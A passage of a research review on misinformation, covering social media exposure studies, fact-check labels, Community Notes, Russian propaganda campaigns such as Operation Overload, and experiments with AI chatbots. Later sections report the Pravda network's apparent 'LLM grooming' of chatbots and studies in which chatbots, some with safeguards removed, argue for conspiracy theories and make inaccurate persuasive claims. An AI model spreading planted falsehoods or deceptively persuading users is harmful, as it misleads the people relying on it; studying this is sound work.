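Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false stories that had recently attracted a lot of attention on social media, and wrote a short statement of each story's main claim. They used participants' ratings of these statements to score how well each person told true from false. Scores could range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing, and the average was about 0.75. Because the researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly, they could check whether a person did worse after spending more time than usual on a platform. This comparison rules out explanations based on stable traits such as education.

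Recorded use did not predict a worse score for any of the four platforms. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly better in both studies, as did people who reported using Twitter more during the pandemic, but these relationships disappeared when the researchers used recorded time instead. They also found no harm among people who called a platform their most important source of news.

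Time spent on YouTube is a crude measure of exposure, because an hour could go to conspiracy theories or to cookery videos. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the averages could hide harm to a minority. But unlike the three-month experiment, their study covered whatever false stories were popular at the time, whether or not the source had repeatedly published false stories.

They also describe two experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. In 2018, people who left for a month had less accurate political knowledge afterward. In 2020, people who left for six weeks before the election knew less about current events, but they were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones and believed three false claims a little less. A feed therefore seems to give people both news and falsehoods, and the balance may vary from year to year.

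### Hiding political leaders on X

In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on X (formerly Twitter). Participants used an app to read X for about four weeks around the 2024 US election. The app hid posts by political leaders for one group, hid both those posts and posts that mentioned the leaders for a second group, and hid nothing for a control group. In all, 648 people completed the final survey.

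Hiding leaders' posts reduced susceptibility to political rumours by 0.42 standard deviations and to false combinations of headlines and pictures by 0.66. It also improved knowledge of national and international news. Hiding posts that mentioned leaders had similar effects. Neither change measurably affected polarisation or trust in government or the media. In many of the experiments on political corrections, too, factual beliefs improved but wider attitudes stayed the same.

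The Facebook experiment would have left most of these posts in place because Meta exempted politicians from its fact-checking programme, so their own posts could not make them repeat offenders. Politicians may also matter more than obscure websites because their followers trust them and journalists repeat what they say. David Rand and Mohsen Mosleh studied 816 politicians and other prominent figures and found that Twitter users who followed those with worse fact-checking records were more likely to share misinformation, according to MIT Sloan. This is only a correlation, and people who like such claims may choose to follow the politicians who make them.

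But the experiment on X has a serious flaw. The researchers recruited the control group in September and October. In October and November, they recruited most of the people whose feeds they changed. They randomly assigned people within each period, but not between the control group and the other two groups. The election took place while most of the later participants were using the app and after most of the control group had finished. Election coverage could have taught the later participants some of the answers to questions about Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and voting fraud. About half of the people in each group also dropped out.

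Jaidka and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* include several checks on the timing. When they analysed only people who had started within three days of somebody in another group, the improvements on misinformation remained. When they instead adjusted for the week in which each person started, the effect of hiding leaders on belief in rumours rose from 0.41 to 1.32. They take this as a sign that timing had hidden part of the effect. But the estimate tripled, so it depends heavily on how the analysis handles timing, and its confidence interval is wide, from 0.58 to 2.05.

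The two groups may also have differed before the experiment began. In the table of baseline results, the average score on the test with headlines and pictures is 3.06 for the group with leaders hidden and 2.54 for the control group. This gap of 0.52 is slightly larger than the intervention's estimated effect, which the researchers put at 0.41 to 0.50 in the same units after allowing for people who dropped out. The table may be mislabelled. The experiment justifies testing the idea again with everyone recruited at once, but it is weak evidence that hiding leaders improves beliefs by this much.

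Other experiments suggest that feeds on X can change attitudes. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes two, with 494 and 1,133 participants. Researchers rewarded some participants for unfollowing highly partisan influencers, and those participants' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group. The effect lasted at least six months.

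In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) cites another experiment, in which X's algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. He contrasts it with a 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, where changing the feed did not measurably affect several political attitudes. He also points out that experiments on individual users miss how a platform changes what people post. If it rewards outrage with a larger audience, users learn to write more of it, and this changes what everyone sees. Changing a few thousand feeds barely alters those rewards, so the treated and control groups both read what the existing system has encouraged.

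### Labels and the posts without them

Platforms can also leave a false post in place and attach a correction. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Martel and Rand combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 participants. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Participants in these survey experiments had to look at each headline, so labels may have less effect in a real feed.

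A label might also make other posts seem more credible, because readers may assume that someone has checked them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this the implied truth effect. Suppose a reader thinks that a headline has a chance *p* of being false, and that fact-checkers label a share *q* of false headlines but no true ones. If she sees no label, the chance that the headline is true becomes

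P(true, given no label) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*).

With *p* at 50% and *q* at 30%, the missing label raises her estimate from 50% to 59%. If she thinks fact-checkers label only 1% of false headlines, it rises to 50.3%. The effect should therefore be larger when readers believe fact-checkers are more thorough.

In one experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, participants who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines had a label, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the unlabelled false headlines. Labelling some true headlines as well removed this increase, presumably because a missing label then meant only that nobody had checked. Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no change in how accurate people thought unlabelled headlines were, so the effect may not appear everywhere. Where it does, it results from incomplete labelling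 and is not a backfire, since belief in the corrected claim still falls.

### Ratings for whole websites

Rating sources avoids some of this problem because a few thousand ratings can cover most of the news people read. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the NewsGuard browser extension in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. Journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content. The extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more and a red one beside links to lower-scoring sites, in search results and on social media.

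In the summer of 2020, researchers randomly encouraged some Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that marks news sites with shields showing their credibility. They surveyed 3,337 people about three weeks later and had browsing records for 968. In the encouraged group, 80% passed compliance checks at both the beginning and the end. The shields did not measurably change which news people read, how much they trusted the media, or how much they believed false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The survey could have detected an effect on beliefs of about 0.07 standard deviations.

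Most people had little to gain from the shields, since more than 65% of those with browsing records had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth with the least reliable news diets, the average score of the sites they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. This could mean people learned which sites to avoid, but Aslett and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and the group contained only about 100 people.

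The shields also did not identify which claims were false. A resident who sees a red shield beside a story about refugees poisoning the reservoir learns that the site is unreliable, but not that a corroded pipe made the water bitter. The lack of an effect on beliefs is therefore weak evidence against detailed corrections.

### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write corrections through the Community Notes programme. Any member can propose a note on a post, and other members rate whether it is helpful. The note becomes public only if members who usually disagree with each other rate it highly. This requirement should make it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it takes time to meet, and most proposed notes never become public.

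Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. To estimate what would have happened without a note, they matched each post that received one with a combination of similar posts that did not. Posts gained about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, but the reduction over a post's whole life was about 12%.

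Most of the difference comes from delay. If a note prevents 46% of later reposts but only 12% of all reposts, then about three quarters of the reposts expected without a note had already happened when it appeared (1 − 0.12/0.46). Faster notes could therefore prevent many more reposts, even with the same wording. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when Twitter expanded the programme, and also suspected that notes came too late.

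In the same data, posts received about 14% fewer views and 22% fewer replies than expected after a note appeared. On X, at least, notes seem to reduce attention to a false post rather than increase it. The figures don't include people who saw a screenshot elsewhere or read about the dispute in a newspaper. They also don't show what readers of the note believed, because someone may decide not to repost a claim he still thinks is true.

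### Who checks posts now

In April 2025, Meta ended third-party fact-checking on Facebook and Instagram in the United States and replaced it with its own version of Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written notes. Meta kept its fact-checking partners in other countries at the time. TikTok began testing volunteer notes in the United States in 2025 while continuing to work with professional fact-checkers. Google, which owns YouTube, told the European Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube's rankings.

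According to Rizoiu, Meta's notes also reduce resharing but usually arrive after a post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, judged the notes an inadequate substitute for fact-checking. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say the intervention they tested is no longer possible in the United States because it relied on fact-checkers to identify repeat offenders. They warn that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably, so their 2020 figures may understate how much Americans see now.

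### Testing one claim at a time

Experiments that remove a source from people's feeds can show what would happen if a platform hid that source, but they can't isolate the effect of repetition because they remove many claims at once, both true and false. To isolate it, researchers would have to choose one false claim, randomly vary how many times each person sees it, and later ask about that claim. Deliberately showing people more falsehoods would be hard to justify, but a platform could randomly hide some of the repetitions users would otherwise see.

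A platform could test corrections by randomly delaying a correction note for some users and surveying both groups about the claim a month later. By including users who had not seen the post before the note appeared, it could check whether notes make new audiences more likely to believe a rumour. Without such a test, the best evidence on that question comes from the laboratory, while platform data mainly show how many people a correction reaches and how late it arrives.

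## Case reports from propaganda campaigns

Investigators have documented how propaganda campaigns repeat false claims, and how some try to exploit the people who correct them. Investigators trace fake accounts, collect emails from the operators and look for the original footage behind doctored videos. This work can show who spread a claim, how they spread it and sometimes why. It shows much less about whether anyone believed the claim, because investigators rarely survey the audience and have no comparison group that never saw the campaign.

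### The firehose of falsehood

*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) is an influential account of Russian propaganda written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Paul and Matthews compared the propaganda to a firehose because it sends a large number of messages through many channels, with little regard for truth. The table lists the model's four elements, with an example of each and the psychological findings that they think explain why it might work.

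| Element | Example | Findings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| High volume on many channels | Paid commenters with a quota of 135 posts per 12-hour shift | A message persuades people more when it comes from several sources |
| Speed and constant repetition | Reviving stories that others had already debunked | People favour the first account they hear, and repetition makes claims seem truer |
| No commitment to truth | An actor on Russian television who posed as the victim of an attack by refugees | False information still influences people after a retraction, and they may forget that it came from an unreliable source |
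| No commitment to consistency | Several incompatible explanations for the downing of Flight MH17 over Ukraine | People can accept a change of story if there seems to be a good reason for it |

Later experiments support some of these matches better than others. Each further repetition adds less to belief, so a firehose campaign probably gains more from reaching new people than from repeating a claim to the same people a thirtieth time.

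Inconsistency is harder to explain, because repetition had no effect in Udry and Barber's experiments when the second statement contradicted the first. Five incompatible stories about MH17 should therefore not make one another more believable, but they could serve a different purpose. In RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul suggests that Russia is pursuing a long-term strategy, aimed more at confusion and distrust than at any immediate gain. If people learn to doubt most sources, they will probably discount the few trustworthy ones too. Corrections are poorly suited to this problem because refuting one story about MH17 does not refute the others, and someone who has concluded that nobody knows what happened has no specific false belief to correct.

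Paul and Matthews wrote that retractions and refutations are "seldom effective", and recommended warning people in advance or getting the true account out first. Meta-analyses of correction experiments suggest that they were too pessimistic, since corrections removed roughly half of a false claim's effect or more. Their point about speed has held up better, because inventing a fact takes less time than checking one. Their case that the firehose works is indirect. They showed that each element resembles something that persuades people in a laboratory, but they did not measure what Russia's audiences believed.

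### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679, is a pro-Russian campaign whose operators send content they have fabricated to fact-checkers and ask whether it is true. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) described it in detail in *Operation Overload*, a report for the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech. They collected more than 250 fabricated items from August 2023 to April 2024.

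The operators usually promote a fake in four steps. They post it on Russian-language Telegram channels, and then Kremlin-aligned websites publish it. On X, some fake accounts post it while others reply to newsrooms, asking them to verify it. Finally, people posing as concerned citizens email fact-checkers from Gmail accounts, with subject lines such as "Please check" and links to the earlier posts. A fact-checker who follows the links finds the story in several places and may think it is spreading naturally. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for Western public holidays, which suggests that the senders were doing it as a job.

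Most of the fakes were short videos, and more than 85% of these carried the logo of a real news outlet. One, with the logo of the German broadcaster BR24, was about a Ukrainian refugee who supposedly stole and ate tropical fish from the Berlin aquarium, where he worked, and ended up in hospital. His photograph came from a Russian dating site. The operators also circulated photographs of graffiti mocking Ukraine or the French president. Of 53 such images, 42 showed signs of digital forgery, though the signs were weak in ten cases. Sometimes the operators put one fake inside another, such as a forged graffiti photograph in a forged screenshot of a newspaper article about it.

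The operators also repeated plots with small changes. Three videos with the logo of *The Times of Israel* accused Ukrainian scammers of stealing $30 million, $1.8 million and $2 million from Israelis. Atanasova and colleagues see this as deliberate use of the illusory truth effect. The tactic could well work, because Ye and colleagues found that rewording a statement does not remove the effect of repetition. But the operators may have reused a plot because that was easier than inventing a new one.

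The investigation's best-known figure is that the campaign targeted more than 800 organisations. This counts organisations in more than 75 countries that fake accounts tagged on X, and includes over 200 accounts of fact-checkers. Some were not deliberate targets, because X automatically tags everyone mentioned in a post when somebody replies to it. The evidence about emails is limited to 221 messages that 20 organisations shared with the investigators.

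The campaign then grew. CheckFirst's 2025 follow-up, *Operation Overload*, counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. Many of the fakes were made or altered with AI, and the operators had impersonated over 180 people and institutions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Stolen voices* (2025) found that about 40% of the videos in its sample from early 2025 combined apparently real footage with AI-generated audio. The operators cloned the voices of academics far more often than those of reporters or police officers, probably because academics carry authority but few viewers know what they sound like. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes a video from a school's YouTube channel in which an academic talked about winning a prize. The operators altered it so that she seemed to be discussing the German elections.

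AI seems to have increased the quantity of such material more than its quality. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* examined Operation Overload and several other campaigns, and found that they had become faster and larger but that their content remained crude.

The campaign was still running in 2026. Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, documented 141 videos from 30 June to 28 August about German state and local elections, or more than two a day. They made false claims about 53 politicians, including accusations of murder, fraud and addiction. Earlier investigations had linked the operation to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that run influence campaigns for the presidential administration. Meyer considers the link probable but not proven. The evidence includes a Telegram channel that appears in a leaked presentation and tactics shared with Doppelgänger,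 a campaign that clones news websites.

### Exhausting fact-checkers or using them

Investigators suspect that the operators contact newsrooms both to waste fact-checkers' time, so that more important falsehoods go unchecked, and to get the claims into respectable publications. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, emphasises the risk that a newsroom gives a fake extra legitimacy by covering it. Atanasova and colleagues go further and argue that the operators want coverage even if it says that the claim is false.

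Atanasova and colleagues' most direct evidence is an email exchange from February 2024. A journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the senders with an assessment of the claims. The sender expressed trust in CORRECTIV's judgment and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". The researchers take this as proof of intent. The exchange suggests intent but doesn't prove it, because the sender was posing as a citizen worried about fake news, and a real concerned citizen might have asked the same thing.

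They also plotted when accounts and websites shared one of the fakes. Sharing peaked when fact-checkers published their debunks and then stopped, apart from scattered reposts weeks later. The operators may have wanted a debunk and dropped the fake once they got one, but the pattern is also consistent with the debunks ending the spread, or with fact-checkers acting when the fake was most visible.

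There is more evidence that the campaign took up fact-checkers' time, though it is hard to say how much. For about 50 fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets, an average of five per fake. Some fakes had dozens of articles written about them, so much of this work was duplicated. We don't know what the same people would otherwise have checked.

The targeted fact-checkers disagree about how much harm the campaign does. The New Arab's *Pro-Kremlin propaganda targets TNA sister publication Misbar, other MENA fact-checkers* (2024) reports that the fact-checking site Misbar received 13 fake requests in about four and a half months. One was about a supposed Banksy mural in Paris showing President Zelensky as a baby on a Nazi politician's lap. Misbar published a full debunk two weeks later. The New Arab counts this as a success for the campaign, but Misbar's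 senior editor said the requests had not affected its work. The head of BR24's fact-checking team said that dealing with fake media content ties up capacity. Fact-checkers in the Balkans reported in SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* that the campaign became less effective as they grew more aware of it and worked together.

The two aims call for different defences. An attempt to waste time harms newsrooms as soon as a fact-checker investigates, even if she publishes nothing, but when the operators want publicity, an investigation does no harm until somebody publishes it. Newsrooms can guard against both by having one of them check a fake, sharing the result privately and publishing only if the public needs it.

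### How many people saw the fakes

Of the 135 fakes that ISD examined on X from January to March 2025, only one drew substantial attention from real users. It falsely claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, and it passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account and other prominent users shared it. Almost all engagement with the rest came from bots, which typically liked and shared a post within a single minute.

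ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found no notable engagement from real users in the following three months. By then X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. Posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually means someone paid for the likes.

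Larger figures can also mislead, because views can be bought. Thirteen TikTok accounts linked to the campaign reached 3 million views before the platform limited their reach, according to Reader Supported News. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, €252 bought 206,234 views and thousands of fake comments. At that price, 3 million views would cost about €3,700.

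The campaign can be rational despite its low engagement. If one fake in 135 goes viral, a campaign that makes 600 can expect about four viral fakes. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success, but cheap AI tools might matter simply by letting campaigns make more fakes, even if no individual fake is more convincing.

The case reports provide much better evidence of what the operators intended and how far their fakes travelled than of whether the fakes affected belief. The impact section in Atanasova and colleagues' report counts articles about the fakes, not people who believed them. A figure of 4.2 million views includes people who scrolled past, laughed or already thought that USAID wasted money. The laboratory estimates suggest that seeing a headline once raises belief in it only slightly.

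Operators' own accounts of their success are not reliable evidence that a campaign worked, because people who run propaganda for a government have an incentive to tell it that the money was well spent. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation of the team behind the Doppelgänger campaign, quotes the line "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens", which apparently comes from the operators themselves.

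### Imitation fact-checkers

Russian propagandists also publish "corrections". The day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people linked to the Russian state launched War on Fakes, a website and Telegram channel. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes how it copies the look and language of Western fact-checkers while spreading Russian disinformation, and how state media promote it heavily. A Russian state outlet runs a similar site called FakeCheck. Russia has also set up an international alliance of fact-checkers that imitates the procedures of the established network.

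An imitation fact-checking site can use corrections to discredit true claims. In experiments, people believe a statement less after they are told it is false, and the verdict need not be right to have this effect. A "fake" stamp on a genuine report of an attack on civilians could therefore reduce belief in the report, at least among readers who trust the stamp. The site could also debunk a claim that nobody had made, to give the impression that the other side is always lying.

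Such sites might also damage trust in fact-checking generally. A reader who sees two fact-checkers reach opposite verdicts may decide that both are partisan. Some campaigns attack real fact-checkers directly. One Operation Overload video claimed that a journalist at France 24 had paid a Ukrainian artist to paint the anti-Zelensky graffiti so that her team could blame Russia. Researchers at Cardiff University argue that these tactics affect public trust, but their evidence covers what the sites do, not how readers respond.

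### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Atanasova and colleagues found Operation Overload's fakes on some of these sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year, far more than its small readership could explain. The project and others suspect that the articles are partly meant for the large language models behind chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

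The articles could reach a chatbot in two ways. Developers train models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages may also appear many times in the training data. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, and may find a Pravda page and summarise it. The second route requires far fewer articles, since one page can be enough if the search finds no better source.

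In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less cause for concern in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

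The audits' results differ partly because they used different prompts. Some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. This is a fair test of how easily someone could misuse a chatbot, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter the claims. In September 2025, Euronews reported a similar figure, false information in one out of three answers, but the test it described was not specifically about the Pravda network.

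Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references to Pravda sites to "data voids", subjects on which few reliable sources exist. If someone asks about an invented scandal that no newspaper has covered, a search may find only the sites that invented it. If they are right, the network benefits more from the lack of reliable coverage than from the volume of its own output. But their study was small, and neither audit could separate the effect of volume from other causes, since a chatbot could have picked up the same claims from Russian state media. Isolating that effect would require controlling how often a model is exposed to a falsehood, as some experiments with chatbots do. Developers have also replaced the models that both audits tested.

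### When to leave a claim alone

Some researchers recommend "strategic silence", which means not covering a false claim to deny it attention. ISD takes a version of this position on Operation Overload. It advises covering the campaign only when a fake attracts real engagement, the operators change tactics, or a large dataset reveals patterns that could help people detect its content. It argues that regular coverage can make a weak operation look powerful and introduce its claims to new audiences. Exposure also does not necessarily stop the operators. In a September 2024 update to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the company's chief technology officer said that its first report had not discouraged them.

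Hardly anyone needs a correction of a fake that few people have seen, which is a better reason for silence than fear of familiarity backfire. Experiments on corrections of unfamiliar claims found no reliable sign of that backfire. Suppose a fake about refugees and crime has reached 2,000 real people, and a newspaper with 500,000 readers debunks it. Even if all 2,000 read that newspaper, 99.6% of its readers learn only that something they had never heard of is untrue. The debunking also takes a day of a reporter's time and gives half a million people a reason to think about refugees and crime.

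Staying silent about a false claim is also risky. Newsrooms can't see what people share in private messages, so a claim may have spread further than it seems. Waiting for proof that it has spread delays the correction, and delay also limits Community Notes on X. In the meantime, people and chatbots searching for the claim may find only the fake. An outlet whose logo appears on a forged video may have to respond anyway, as BR24 did when it published an article denying that a video was its own.

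As a compromise, CheckFirst asks journalists who mention one of the fakes to explain the campaign behind it, because reporting on isolated fakes can amplify them. This is a form of prebunking, since readers who learn that Russian operators put stolen logos on short videos can use that knowledge when they see a new one, whereas a debunk of the aquarium story helps only with that story. Explaining the campaign also lets a newsroom put a record online that people can find, without giving each fake its own headline.

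The most practical test of whether to correct a claim separately is how far it has already spread. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips proposed asking whether a story has passed a tipping point by moving beyond the community where it began. A newsroom applying this test needs to discount bot activity and anonymous requests for verification, since Operation Overload manufactures both. Better signs of spread are questions from readers it knows, or a politician or popular account repeating the claim. Without such signs, the newsroom can alert the platform and whoever the fake impersonates, share its findings with other newsrooms and keep a correction ready. It should publish the correction as soon as such signs appear.

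The threshold can be fairly low, about one resident in thirteen in the reservoir example. It applies to the people who will see the correction, not to the whole country. A claim that could cause immediate harm deserves a faster response. Before the German election of February 2025, for example, Operation Overload spread fake warnings of terrorist attacks at polling stations, and a voter who believed one might have stayed home.

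By this test, the story of the stolen fish did not need its own article, while the USAID video did. The town council should say nothing publicly about the refugees if the only sign of the rumour is an anonymous email asking whether it is true. If parents are discussing it at the school gate, the council should answer that day.

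## Experiments with AI chatbots

A resident who hears the reservoir rumour may ask a chatbot about it before the council has said anything. The chatbot may correct the rumour, argue for it, or start to agree with her if she keeps repeating it. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly since 2024.

### Arguing with believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their evidence over three rounds of conversation, and participants rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

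The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Some ordinary fact-checks lose their effect within weeks.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses included 2,044 believers and again showed a reduction of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. These experiments are useful because many of the later studies share authors with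 the first.

These conversations repeat the false belief far more than an ordinary correction does. Participants write it down, defend it, read a summary of it, rate the summary and then discuss it at length. If this repetition outweighed the correction, belief should have risen, particularly after two months, once people had time to forget the chatbot's arguments. But believers already know their theory well, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who first hear of a theory from a chatbot.

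### What makes the conversations work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out why the conversations work. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4. In the second, 903 believers either talked to the newer GPT-5.2 or read a single message from it.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
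| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Single message answering the participant's evidence | 11.8 |
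| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning made a clear difference. That chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling. This version was the closest in the experiment to a bare denial, and belief still fell slightly. The instruction removed several things at once, including sources and alternative explanations, so we can't tell which mattered most. The first experiment may also have missed smaller effects of the other changes, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half the effect of the standard conversation.

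People don't seem to change their minds just because they think a machine is impartial. ScienceUpFirst's summary of an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not participants knew they were talking to an AI. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but even when trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated one. A chatbot might therefore help a resident who would dismiss the same facts if they came from the council.

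The standardised effect in the second experiment was 0.88, much larger than for most corrections. This is partly because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, which made the initial ratings less spread out. Dividing the same difference of about 13 points by the spread of ratings after the standard conversation in the first experiment gives about 0.5.

The average participant still believed the theory after talking with GPT-5.2. Average belief ratings fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is well above the midpoint. About 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

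### When there are few facts to offer

If chatbots reduce belief mainly by supplying facts, they should be less effective when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants. Conversations about participants' own conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about seven points more than unrelated conversations did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot used less evidence and more often urged people to wait for evidence.

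Another group read a list of the known facts. Their belief was only about one point lower than the control group's, so facts may need to address a person's particular reasons for believing a claim. The conversation may also have held people's attention better than the list.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to believe that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no measurable effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church, though participants agreed slightly less with general conspiracy theories.

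Political commitment doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A chatbot that answered their claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than a simple statement that the claims were wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring them to the information behind the claims.

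Some evidence suggests that these conversations can also affect a core message. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that the conversations durably reduced these beliefs and made people more favourable towards Jews. In most of the political experiments, correcting a fact did not change attitudes. An antisemitic conspiracy theory is itself an accusation against Jews, so refuting it challenges the hostile message more directly than correcting a migration statistic would. An organisation that campaigns against antisemitism supported the study, and the result needs independent replication.

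### Persuading people about politics

A chatbot can use the same method to argue for a party or a policy. The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation.

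A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the average to 10.6. Instructions based on psychological theories helped less, and some, such as appealing to the user's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point. This is consistent with the advantage of answering people's own reasons, because in any conversation the model can respond to what the user has just said without having that information.

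The researchers also counted factual claims. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, and its strength is uncertain because there were just eight kinds of instruction. But *Just the Facts* found much the same thing by randomly removing the facts, which makes it more likely that facts cause the persuasion.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

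A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The effect faded faster than in the conspiracy experiments, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue. Conversation was 41% more effective than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more effective with another. The message therefore had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect, close to the 79% that *Just the Facts* estimated for a single message about a conspiracy theory.

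*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots' persuasiveness before real elections, with about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate towards that candidate by up to about 4 points out of 100 in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts made them much less persuasive. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

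### Arguing for a falsehood

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of correction and deception. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either against the theory or for it. The chatbots had permission to lie unless they were told to be truthful.

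| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

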